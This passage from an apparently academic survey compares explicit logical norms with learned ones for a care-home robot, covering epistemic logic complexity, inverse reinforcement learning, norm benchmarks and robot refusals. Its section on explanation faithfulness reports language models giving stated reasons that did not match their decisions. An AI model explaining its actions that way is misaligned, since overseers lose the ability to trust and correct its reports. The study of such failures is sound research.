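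Defenders of explicit norms can also reply that the argument, if sound, counts against learning from examples, because a training set is finite too. McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone who seems to be adding 2 reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The earlier numbers were compatible with this continuation. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do likewise. A rule in words would at least have specified which features count, but the boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, or that he put the hat under the seat.

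This reply refutes the expectation that learning will guarantee correct behaviour, but it does not show that rules and trained models do equally well. A rule can use only the features it names, while a model that takes in whole images and conversations may respond sensibly to grief even without a symbol for it. People also learn manners from a finite number of examples, and most of them learn well enough to get by, but experiments are needed to find out whether robots do too.

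Given this argument, we cannot be confident that a fixed list of norms will never go wrong, but that is no reason to leave N1 to N5, especially N4, unwritten.

### Beliefs about what others believe

The second difficulty would remain even if the relevant features were finite. In Bicchieri's theory, people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they ought to. Stating this for N1 requires a belief operator that can apply to sentences about belief.

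Such operators can also reduce the number of exceptions a norm needs, because the norm can state the belief it is meant to produce. N1 needed an exception for a resident who is hard of hearing and prefers a flashing light. If the norm instead required the robot to make sure that the resident believes someone is at the door, it would cover the light, the knock and the loud television together.

Modal logic treats belief much as it treats obligation. B_r(p), "the robot believes p", is true if p holds in every world compatible with the robot's beliefs. With s for the resident, the normative expectation behind N1 becomes

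about_to_enter → B_r(B_s(O(knock)))

This means that when the robot is about to enter, it believes that the resident believes it ought to knock. One defect of such a logic is that every agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If a resident knows that tea comes after the laundry and that the laundry is late, the robot will conclude that she expects her tea to be late, even though she may not have connected the two facts and may be waiting for it.

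First-order logic can express beliefs without a special operator. McCarthy treats concepts as objects, so a formula can relate a person to a concept just as it relates a person to a room. The program must then keep concepts separate from the things they refer to, because a resident can believe that the night nurse is outside without believing that Anna is outside, even if Anna is the night nurse.

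The deontic cognitive event calculus, which Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues developed at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, combines several of these tools. Its event calculus describes which events happen and what they start or stop, and it adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, says, desires, intends and ought to do, each with a time attached. It includes first-order logic, so it can express general statements about all residents. It can also express that the robot believed at noon that it had an invitation, and learned a minute later that the resident had said "not now". That is enough to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate intrusion when the robot apologises.

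Even this language cannot easily express that *most* people follow a norm, because first-order logic cannot define "most" for communities of every size. For a home with 30 residents, an engineer can write "at least 16" instead.

Ribino and Lodato describe a much lighter framework, the one behind the simulated robot that could give up on politeness. It follows the belief-desire-intention model and has three layers. The top layer stores beliefs, goals, norms and expectations in the programming language AgentSpeak, the middle layer chooses goals and tasks, and the bottom layer carries out the tasks in Python. Politeness is a "qualitative goal", which the robot keeps pursuing because no final state would complete it. In one simulation that Ribino and colleagues report, the robot is sitting in a post office when an elderly person comes in. A norm makes giving up the seat desirable, so the robot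 stands and then hears "Thanks", which meets its expectation.

An expectation in this framework is a pair ⟨n, es⟩, where n is a norm the robot has followed and es is a condition that should later become true. Ribino and colleagues start from a definition of a norm that includes beliefs about what others do and expect, but the stored norm has no field for either. The program represents only what the robot expects to happen next, so it cannot represent what a resident expects of the robot.

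This omission can lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a resident never returns the robot's greetings because she doesn't hear them. After enough unanswered greetings, the robot stops being polite altogether, so it no longer apologises when it bumps into people. If its program could represent "she does not believe that I greeted her", the robot could speak louder instead. Ribino and colleagues say they intend to use expectations for more complex reasoning in future.

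### What the extra expressiveness costs

In return, the framework is fast, because its conditions refer only to a stored set of facts and anything missing counts as false. The program can therefore check its list of norms in one pass. Richer languages lose this advantage. McCarthy calls a theory epistemologically adequate if some program could reach its goal using the theory's deductions, however slowly, and heuristically inadequate if no program could do so at a reasonable speed.

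The table gives the worst-case difficulty of checking whether a set of statements is consistent or, for ASP, whether a program has an answer. *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (Halpern and Moses, 1992) gives the results for belief, which assume that people's beliefs are consistent and that people know what they believe. "NP-complete" means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time.

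| Language | Example of what it can express | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple if-then rules without "or" or "not" | A call for help requires entry | Linear time |
| Propositional logic | The resident is asleep or out | NP-complete |
| ASP without "or" in conclusions or general variables | Knock unless there is an exception | NP-complete |
| Belief, one believer | The robot believes that it has an invitation | NP-complete |
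| Belief, two or more believers | The robot believes that the resident expects a knock | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with common belief | Everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on | EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order logic | Every resident has a key-holder | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no program can answer every such question correctly in finite time. The deontic cognitive event calculus inherits this problem, and restricting its first-order part may not be enough to avoid it. First-order logic is decidable if it can describe only properties of single things, such as being asleep, and not relations between them. Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that adding a modal operator to that restricted language makes it undecidable again.

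Planning makes the computation harder still. Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether an ordinary plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Bolander and Andersen proved in *Epistemic Planning for Single- and Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) that the question is undecidable in general when actions can change what several agents believe about one another's beliefs.

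These are worst cases, and a care-home robot can avoid many of them. It rarely needs to reason about beliefs as deeply nested as what the nurse thinks the resident thinks the robot thinks. Halpern showed in 1995 that checking consistency for several believers becomes NP-complete again if the depth of nesting is limited to a fixed level. If the set of basic propositions is also fixed, the check takes linear time, although the constant factor can be enormous.

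McCarthy recommends storing some knowledge as sentences, compiling some into faster forms, and often keeping the same knowledge in both. A ball player watches the ball out of habit, but he also knows that he should as a sentence he can pass on. N1 could likewise exist both as a readable norm about the resident's beliefs and as a quick routine that knocks or flashes the light.

Limiting whose beliefs the robot tracks also reduces the number of possible statements. For example, a statement might consist of one of 20 basic facts or its negation, preceded by two belief operators, each of which may also be negated. If the robot tracks the beliefs of 30 residents and itself, there are 40 × 62² = 153,760 possible statements. If it tracks only its own beliefs and those of the resident it is visiting, there are 40 × 4² = 640.

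## Norms learned from data and left implicit

Someone had to write N1 to N5 and every exception to them. Engineers can avoid most of that writing by training a model on examples of acceptable conduct, or on text in which people discuss it.

Learning works best where a norm varies smoothly and people would struggle to describe how. Suppose people passing each other in the care home leave 50 centimetres between them in a corridor 1.6 metres wide, and 90 centimetres in one 2.4 metres wide. A model trained on both will probably leave about 70 centimetres in a 2-metre corridor, though nobody chose that number. Fuzzy rules also vary smoothly, but somebody has to choose the words and draw the curves. *RLSLM* (2025), which combines a rule-based model of walking with learning, argues that designers have mostly derived social rules from intuition, dataset statistics or physics. Few of those rules rest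 on experiments with people, so the paths they produce can look unnatural.

Learned models may also cover situations that no rule mentions. If a nurse tells a language model that the resident of room 12 has just fallen asleep after a night of pain, the model may well advise against knocking, even though nobody wrote that exception. Letting a robot watch people and work out what they value also saves labour. Daniel Kasenberg, who co-authored the main critique of this approach, explains in the blog post *AI Ethics* that it is appealing because nobody has to write down "every little moral norm and social convention".

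### Three ways to learn a norm

In imitation learning, an engineer records what people do, or records the robot while steering it by hand. Training then adjusts a policy π until its choices are close to the recorded ones, for instance by minimising the sum of ‖π(s) − a‖² over all recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. This sum doesn't distinguish norms from habits, so if the staff knock at bedroom doors and also linger by the linen cupboard, training pushes the policy towards both. The norm is spread over the policy's parameters, so to change it, an engineer has to change the recordings and train again.

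Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a reward, a number that scores each step, and finds a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Suppose a nurse walks four seconds out of her way to avoid passing close behind a resident's chair, but squeezes past when the detour would take ten. If she is maximising some reward, passing close lowers it by as much as a detour of between four and ten seconds would. A robot with that number can plan routes through rooms she has never crossed, which it could not do by copying her steps.

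An engineer can edit the number, but it has the same weaknesses as the planner's knocking penalty. The engineer can't tell from the number why the nurse keeps away, and a higher penalty for delay can outweigh it.

Instead of using demonstrations, engineers can ask a large language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, what would be appropriate. Such a model's knowledge of norms is spread over its parameters, where a care-home manager cannot edit it. But a line in the prompt, such as "Knock before entering a resident's room", is a stored item that the manager can read and delete, so it meets two of the three conditions for an explicit norm. Engineers still need to test whether the model draws the right conclusions from that line.

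### Passing people in a corridor

Navigation is a good test case for learned norms because researchers can measure distance, speed and smoothness, but few people could state the rules they follow when walking past someone. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of RL with neural networks, concludes that these methods significantly improve safety and human acceptance over traditional approaches. It also finds that researchers evaluate their systems in different ways, have no standard social metrics and struggle to transfer policies from simulation to real robots, which makes the claimed improvement hard to verify.

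In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight controllers on a real wheeled robot in the same eight situations, such as meeting someone in a hallway or turning into a narrow passage as someone comes out. They repeated each combination five times. Thirty volunteers walked around the robot and rated it. Of the 320 runs, 278 succeeded. The robot hit a person in 7 and an obstacle in 8, ran out of time in 24, and failed because of its navigation software in 3.

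Engineers had written all eight controllers by hand. Trepella and colleagues had meant to include learned policies, but most of those trained with social costs performed poorly outside simulation. One popular model could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the others made 20 a second. At its top speed of 0.6 metres per second, the robot would travel 1.2 metres between decisions, the full depth of personal space as the study defines it. A faster computer would fix the delay. Poor performance in the real world is a more serious problem, but it is evidence against the policies that were available, not against learning in general.

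The most reliable controller, which completed all 40 of its runs, was the Dynamic Window Approach, a classic planner that samples possible speeds and turns. It had an added penalty for moving close to people, especially in front of them. The penalty is a separate module that an engineer can inspect and remove, so it comes closer to an explicit norm than a trained policy does. But the planner cannot use it to infer that the robot ought to have kept away.

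People wanted more from the robot than distance. In the narrow turn, the controller that kept furthest from people, at an average of 0.83 metres, finished only one run in five and got the lowest overall rating, 2.38 out of 5. It tended to stop halfway round the corner just as a pedestrian appeared. A planner with no social cost got the highest rating, 3.85. It kept 0.50 metres away and finished three runs. Because there were so few runs, Trepella and colleagues treat most such differences as tendencies. Still, the ratings suggest that N5 is incomplete, since people also mind a robot that hesitates in their way.

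A model trained on how people move might learn that trade-off without anyone formulating it. *HumAIN* (2026) describes a learned policy that steers the same type of robot from a camera image. The robot moved left when someone approached diagonally from the right, and right when someone approached from the left. In head-on and crossing encounters, the rival methods often failed to yield in time. These demonstrations cover a handful of scenes, and the developers say the policy is not yet robust enough for general use.

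The two studies also differ in what the robot had to perceive. Trepella and colleagues gave their robot people's positions from ten motion-capture cameras, with errors of millimetres, while the *HumAIN* robot had no tracking data. A care home won't have motion capture, so a fair comparison would require the hand-written controllers to find people with the robot's own sensors.

One drawback of learning norms from data is that, as *Think When It Matters* (2026) notes, modelling the nuances of social behaviour typically requires large datasets. The paper combines an RL policy with a vision-language model that reasons about the scene only under certain conditions.

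### Can a reward do the work of a norm?

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot bring machines' behaviour into line with human values. They were responding to a proposal by Stuart Russell and colleagues to use IRL for that purpose.

Arnold and colleagues' simplest objection to IRL is that it copies bad behaviour along with good. In an imaginary shop, a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and a thief who gets caught incurs a penalty of 100. Buying the trinket yields 30. Stealing it yields 60 − 100p, where p is the probability of getting caught, so stealing yields more whenever p is below 0.3 (ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop). An IRL system that watches such agents will learn to steal. Similarly, a care-home robot that watches hurried staff will learn to walk in without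 knocking. They concede that every method of learning morality by observation has this problem, but they think it is harder to fix in IRL because the system stores no norm that someone could correct.

Good behaviour also leaves gaps in the data. An IRL system learns only from what the people it observes do, and norms exist partly to keep an agent out of certain situations altogether. If the staff never intrude on residents, the robot never sees anyone apologise for an intrusion, so it has no examples of N3. In general, the better people behave, the fewer examples of contrary-to-duty norms the data will contain.

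A system that learns from observation can also miss what different actions have in common. One carer calls a nurse when a resident is in pain, and another sits down and holds the resident's hand. Both follow the norm of attending to someone in pain, but a system that compares only their actions will treat them as contradictory. Arnold and colleagues add that people judge conduct partly by intentions, reasons and what the agent would have done otherwise, none of which an inferred reward records.

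Their formal argument concerns norms that depend on the past. It uses three abstract states, but a tea round has the same structure. The robot moves between the kitchen, the corridor and room 12, and has two norms:

- After leaving the kitchen, go through the corridor to room 12.
- After leaving room 12, go through the corridor but not back to room 12.

In the corridor, the right direction therefore alternates. A Markov reward depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. No such reward makes following the norms better than every way of breaking them, because at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in the same state. That policy turns the same way in the corridor every time. Always turning towards room 12 breaks the second norm on every trip after the first, and always turning towards the kitchen breaks the first norm every time. Tossing a coin in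 the corridor would be better, but it would still send the robot the wrong way about half the time. A reward of zero everywhere would make the correct route one of the best, but only because all routes would be equally good.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves a more general result. A task can be specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of events that policies produce. For each kind of specification, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

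A robot that passes people in two corridors can show how this happens. Suppose the care home doesn't mind which side it keeps to, provided that it keeps to the same side in both. Let V(left, right) be the total reward for keeping left in the first corridor and right in the second. The choice in one corridor doesn't affect events in the other, so each total is the sum of one part for each corridor, and

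V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left)

The two consistent policies therefore cannot both score higher than the two inconsistent ones. In practice, the home could simply reward keeping right, since nobody needed the freedom to choose a side. Abel and colleagues also supply algorithms that determine, in polynomial time, whether a task has a suitable reward in a given environment and construct one if it does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three classes of task likely to matter in practice, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the agent must limit risk.

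One reply is to let the reward depend on history. In the tea round, one extra bit recording whether the robot last left the kitchen or room 12 solves the problem. For passing people, a bit recording which side the robot used in the first corridor is enough. Arnold and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that if each state contained the robot's whole history, the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. IRL could work if each state contained only the morally relevant part of that history, a method they call "moral splitting", but something outside IRL would have to select that part. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner tracks history with automata built from explicit norms. The increase in states is manageable for a short list of norms, since five norms that need one bit each multiply the number of states by 32.

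Neural networks with memory weaken the objection further. The survey of learned navigation includes recurrent and transformer networks, which process sequences and can learn from data which past events matter. The mathematical results therefore give little reason to think that a trained robot cannot follow N1 or N3. The objections about bad examples, missing examples and correction are more serious because extra memory does not address them.

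### Which mug?

Language models may suffer less from missing examples, because people write about intrusions and apologies that a robot might never witness. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) tests whether these models can use norms to work out what a speaker means. Someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" probably wants the clean one, but someone washing up probably wants a dirty one.

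They built the test, called SNIC, in four steps:

1. They wrote 120 short scenes around seven norms and two norm conflicts. Each scene has five to seven objects, an ambiguous request, and one object that the norm picks out.
2. They recruited 210 people online, who each read six scenes, ticked the object or objects the speaker meant, and explained why.
3. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most.
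4. A program varied the objects and settings in these scenes to produce 9,000 cases, 1,000 for each norm or conflict.

In one generated case, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug". Taylor is next to a clean mug, two dirty ones, a calculator, a pen and a notebook.

The people in the study often disagreed, even about the 51 scenes that remained. Kappa in the table measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

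| Norm or conflict | Scenes | Chose only the expected object | Chose it with others | Did not choose it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve with clean kitchen items | 16 | 58.6% | 33.1% | 8.3% | 0.215 |
| When cleaning, clean dirty items | 10 | 48.9% | 34.1% | 17.0% | 0.166 |
| Cook with clean tools | 6 | 57.9% | 24.6% | 17.5% | 0.073 |
| Do not serve with decorative items | 2 | 52.9% | 29.4% | 17.6% | −0.113 |
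| Do not clean items that someone is using | 2 | 64.7% | 23.5% | 11.8% | −0.112 |
| When cleaning, deal with hazards first | 4 | 37.1% | 42.9% | 20.0% | 0.033 |
| In general, deal with hazards first | 3 | 41.4% | 34.5% | 24.1% | −0.074 |
| Conflict: hazards before dirty items | 3 | 37.0% | 44.4% | 18.5% | −0.058 |
| Conflict (library): dirty items on the floor before books | 5 | 31.1% | 40.0% | 28.9% | −0.013 |

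Of all 460 answers, exactly half picked only the expected object, and another third picked it along with others. The kappas make agreement look slightly worse than it was. About 92% of the answers for the first norm included the expected object, so two people would agree on whether to include it about 85% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.215 therefore means they agreed about 88% of the time. The share of answers that picked only the expected object is more informative, because a robot usually has to hand over one mug.

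The expected answers in SNIC are therefore popular choices rather than settled facts about what the norm requires. The selection of scenes also makes these answers look more reliable than they are. Abrams and colleagues dropped 69 scenes in which the object their norm picked out was not the most popular choice, so their predictions about people were wrong more often than right. Nobody checked the 9,000 generated cases separately, and two of the norms are based on only two scenes each.

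Abrams and colleagues tested twelve models, ranging from small open ones in the Granite, Phi, Llama and Qwen families to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. Each model saw the cases in three forms: as an English description, with a symbolic version of the scene added (facts such as "object 2 is a clean mug" in the logic-programming language Prolog), and with a list of all the norms added as well. These are some of the scores:

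| Model | Description | With symbolic version | With norms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0% | 38.7% | 54.4% |
| Granite-3 2B | 27.5% | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

The symbolic version made little difference on average but helped some models and badly hurt others. Because it always came with the English description, the test doesn't show how well models can work from logic alone.

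Adding the norms made by far the largest difference. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of implicit norms but can follow norms they are given. The evidence that they can follow given norms is strong, at least for the larger models. It is less certain that they lack knowledge of implicit norms, because the same norms determined the correct answers. A score of 99.6% means near-perfect agreement with the list of norms, and the participants' agreement with it was lower.

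People would have scored roughly 67% on the 51 original scenes if the participants who ticked several objects had been allowed only one, and half of them had then picked the expected object. Eleven of the models scored between 39% and 69% on those scenes without the list. The best models may have been no worse than people, though with only 51 questions, each score could be off by about 14 points.

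When norms conflicted, models that did well at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to do badly at prioritising hazards over dirty items. Abrams and colleagues attribute this to a poor ranking of norms, but a model that favoured clean objects would produce the same pattern.

The test deliberately excludes asking "Which mug?" Given how divided people were, a robot in a live conversation should probably ask.

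### Choosing the next action

In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) find a much wider gap between people and models. Their benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. The questions concern safety, privacy, politeness and other norms, which often conflict. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. A model must choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best reason for it.

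People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and GPT-4o scored 39.8%. Giving the same answer to every question would have scored 25.3%. Gemini's score fell to 22.1% without the video, so the wording of the answers alone could not explain its higher score.

The high human score is partly due to how Rezaei and colleagues chose the questions. Two people had to validate each one, the researchers settled disagreements, and the process removed more than half of the initial material. *EgoNormia* thus tests cases where people can agree, whereas many SNIC scenes have no clear human answer. It is therefore better evidence than SNIC that models fall short, but a poorer guide to how often a robot will face a question with a clear answer.

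Simple norms were easier for the same generation of models. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models on five norms, and GPT-4o reached 98.75% accuracy on text and 92.5% on images. The models did worse on metanorms, which concern how to treat people who break norms or fail to punish those who do. GPT-4o's much lower score on *EgoNormia* suggests that its main difficulty was choosing among several plausible actions.

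All of these models are now old, but newer tests have found related problems. *EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a pilot with 543 *EgoNormia* questions, in which researchers added an action visible in the video as an extra option. Models chose this action much more often than they chose a random extra option, and their accuracy fell. A care-home robot with the same tendency might see a nurse walk into a room and follow her in, although only she has permission to enter.

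*NoRA* (2026) criticises *EgoNormia*'s multiple-choice format as too crude to diagnose how a model reasons about what to do. *NormAct* instead has models plan whole sequences of actions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted 550 everyday tasks that they could complete with or without breaking an unstated norm. They achieved the goal in 67.4% of attempts but complied with the norm in only 24.7%. A hint about the general category of norm improved compliance, and stating the rule improved it further. These models are more recent than those in *EgoNormia*, but newer ones have since replaced them too.

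The two benchmarks seem to disagree about the cause of the failures. Rezaei and colleagues analysed models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. In *NormAct*, a description of the relevant objects and their positions helped Gemini 3 Pro more than general norms retrieved from a large database. Both results would make sense if a model can recognise a closed door and has learned that people knock, but does not use the door as a cue to knock when planning to deliver tea. Written reasoning is also weak evidence of what caused a model's answer.

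Retrieval worked better when Rezaei and colleagues drew on their own benchmark, *EgoNormia*. It raised scores by 10% on held-out *EgoNormia* questions and nearly doubled them on videos of robots. Examples of similar situations may therefore help a model more than general statements of norms do.

### Rules and learned models on the same task

Very few studies directly compare explicit norms with learned ones. Trepella and colleagues tested only hand-written controllers. *Point of View* (2026) has people judge the sociability of two paths taken by the same robot, one from a learned policy and one from the Dynamic Window Approach, but the standard form of that planner has no social norms. SONAR with its rules did better than a chatbot with the rules switched off, but the chatbot was also more passive. Olson and colleagues did not compare SocialBot with a language model.

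Arnold and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with and without a logical norm on a grid of nine squares with two goals. Without the norm, the agent learns to go to the nearer goal, which is forbidden. When they add a norm against entering that square, the agent learns to go to the other goal. They propose combining norms with learning in robots generally, so that the norms rule out some actions and learning finds the best of the rest. The grid illustrates the proposal well, but the outcome of the test was certain in advance.

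SNIC and *NormAct* come closest to a real test, since each gives the same model the same cases with and without a stated rule. Stating the rule helped in both, but because both conditions use a learned model, the results don't show how an explicit system would perform without one. SNIC is also unsuitable for testing such a system, because its norms determined the expected answers. A short logic program containing those norms should score close to 100% on the symbolic scenes.

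A more informative experiment would test an explicit set of norms and a trained policy on the same robot, with the same camera and residents. It should include situations that neither the rules' author nor the training data covered, because learned models are supposed to have their greatest advantage there. It should also change a norm halfway through, for instance by having a resident ask the robot to stop knocking, and measure how long each system takes to comply and what else changes in its behaviour.

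## Explaining, refusing and taking correction in conversation

Residents and visitors will also talk to the care-home robot about its norms. If the robot knocks but does not enter, a resident may ask, "Why did you not come in?" On its next visit, her nephew may call from inside the room, "Come in without knocking." Later she may tell it, "From now on, knock only at night." A robot that behaves correctly at every door may still be unable to reply well to any of these remarks.

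### "Why did you not come in?"

Suppose the robot brought tea to room 12, knocked, heard no answer and left the tray outside. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, describe a program that can answer such a question from stored norms. The norms are formulas in a version of LTL that can refer to objects. N2 becomes

⟨r⟩. G ¬(enter(r) ∧ ¬invited(r))

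The r in angle brackets makes the violation cost rise with each room the robot enters uninvited. Each norm also has a weight and a priority. Weights matter only between norms of equal priority, because the planner uses the lexicographic ordering that Kasenberg and Scheutz left for future work in 2017.

When someone asks why the robot acted in a certain way, the program goes through three steps:

1. It checks whether the robot did act that way. If the robot had in fact come in while the resident was asleep, it would reply, "I came in."
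2. It checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. If a bed had blocked the door, it would reply that coming in was impossible.
3. If there was an alternative, it constructs one and compares the violation costs of the two courses of action. The reply states whether the alternative would have broken more important rules.

In room 12, the alternative was to open the door and put the tea on the table. That would have broken N2, so the robot answers, "I could have come in, but that would have broken more important rules." The resident can then ask how the robot would have come in, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse.

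An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the behaviour. This one is faithful because it cites the same norms and priorities that the planner used to choose the plan. It can still be wrong about the world. If the resident did call "come in" but the microphone missed it, the robot will report that it had no invitation, as its own records show. When she replies, "But I invited you", staff can tell that the microphone needs checking.

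Kasenberg and colleagues' program can give reasons for a violation but cannot explain accidents, because they assume that the robot always acts optimally in a world without chance. Malle and Scheutz observe in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* that people expect reasons for an intentional violation and causes for an unintentional one. A robot that entered because of a call for help should cite N4, while one that misheard "not now" should report the mishearing.

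They tested the explanations on 89 people recruited online, who read five dialogues about a shopping robot. The robot had money for either a pair of glasses or a watch, its user wanted both, and it had a stronger norm against stealing. The study compared three versions of its answers:

- the program's full explanations in English;
- the same explanations with the formulas almost untranslated, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing";
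- short, vague answers written by the researchers, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules."

People rated the full explanations easier to understand than either alternative and felt they understood the robot's decisions better. Which version they read accounted for about a quarter of the variation in both ratings and 12% of the variation in trust. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that their method increased trust relative to both alternatives, but the difference from the vague answers was not significant (p = 0.06). Nobody tested whether readers could predict what the robot would do next, which would have been a better measure of understanding than their own ratings.

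### A fluent answer from a language model

A trained policy that outputs only movements gives the robot no way to answer the resident's question. Engineers can add software that estimates which inputs influenced a decision. But a robot makes hundreds of interdependent decisions a second, and *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that explaining each one separately misses the reasoning that connects them.

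A large language model will answer at once, and probably more gracefully than a program whose replies refer to "more important rules". It might say, "I knocked, but I didn't hear you and I didn't want to disturb you." If residents only want a pleasant and plausible reply, a language model seems to remove one of the main reasons for storing norms explicitly. But the reply helps people predict or repair the robot only if it faithfully reports why the robot acted as it did.

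Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well such explanations help an observer predict a model's decisions. They had 18 language models decide cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each decision. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

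(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is one third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. The explanations therefore contain some information about how the models decide.

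Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, also led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that it would avoid intervening because the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, again killing the men. A care-home robot could likewise tell a woman that it stays out of rooms when nobody answers, and then walk in on a man who hasn't answered.

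These were decisions in text, and the link between stated reasons and actions may be looser in models that control vehicles or robots. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 scenes to compare a driving model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version often chose better paths even where its written reasoning was no better or had become worse. Rewarding consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the action made the reasoning more faithful by the study's measure. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write consistent reasons and still choose its action by a different process.

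*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes ways to shorten the delay that written reasoning causes in a robot. But when the reasoning ran asynchronously, the robot's actions generally depended less on it, probably because the reasoning lagged behind events.

People's explanations are not always faithful either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that experimenters had secretly switched. Residents already live with unfaithful explanations from staff and could accept them from a robot in small talk, but a technician who has to find out why the robot keeps missing invitations needs a faithful one.

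### When a faithful answer does not help

The opposite objection is that a faithful record of the rules may still be useless to a resident, and the shopping study supports it. Although the nearly untranslated formulas contained all the relevant information, people understood them less well than the full explanations and rated them no better than the vague answers.

Translating a norm into words by fixed steps can also produce a misleading sentence. N4 in the required form is G ¬(calls_for_help ∧ ¬enter). The procedure of Kasenberg and colleagues puts the part without a "not" first, so the robot would announce something like "I must make sure that the resident does not call for help while not entering." A listener might conclude that the robot is supposed to stop her from calling for help.

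A language model can word an explanation while stored norms supply its content. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) reports that this approach made explanations from a formal knowledge base clearer and shorter in an industrial setting, but leaves the effect on users' trust to future research. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes robots that adjust the level of detail to the listener. For example, the resident may want one sentence, while her daughter may want to know exactly when the robot knocked.

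*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) discusses another method, in which the language model retrieves the relevant entries from the robot's log before answering. Its answers are then less likely to include events that never happened. If the robot uses explicit norms, the log can also record that N2 ruled out entering. The log of a robot running a trained policy contains only what it sensed and did, so the model's explanation of why it acted is still a guess.

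### "Come in without knocking"

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its social role must oblige it to do the task, and the task must not violate a norm. They express the last two conditions in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) → goal(α, φ)

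A robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and nothing permits it not to. The obligation depends on who is speaking. A supervisor can assign ordinary tasks, but only an administrator can assign certain reserved ones.

The nephew in room 12 is neither, so the robot has no obligation to obey him. If a nurse gives the same instruction, the robot is obliged to obey unless the second half of the rule permits it to refrain. In the published system, only danger permits this. A care home could add unannounced entry as another ground, and the robot would then decline. When the resident calls "Come in without knocking", her words count as an invitation under N2 and as an exception to N1, and the robot goes in.

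Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their rules on a Nao robot standing near the edge of a table. When told to walk forward, the robot began, but its sonar found no support ahead, so it refused and gave that as the reason. The program stored the missing support as a fact from which it could derive danger, so when the person repeated the command, the robot refused before trying. The person then said, "I will catch you." This created an exception to the rule about danger, and the robot walked at the next command.

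Giving a reason for the refusal was useful in the demonstration because the person learned which fact to change. One weakness is that the robot accepted the promise without evidence that the person would keep it. The nephew could get past N2 in the same way by saying, "She's expecting you." The rule is also too blunt, since the robot refuses whenever it has permission to refuse. Briggs and Scheutz present the system as a proof of concept, and they wrote the lookup of explanations by hand.

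People will sometimes have good reason to overrule a robot's refusal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) calls for a chain of command through which they can do so. Its examples include a robot that refuses to fetch a beer for an alcoholic. In a care home, staff might well disagree about who should make the final decision in such a case.

### How strongly to refuse

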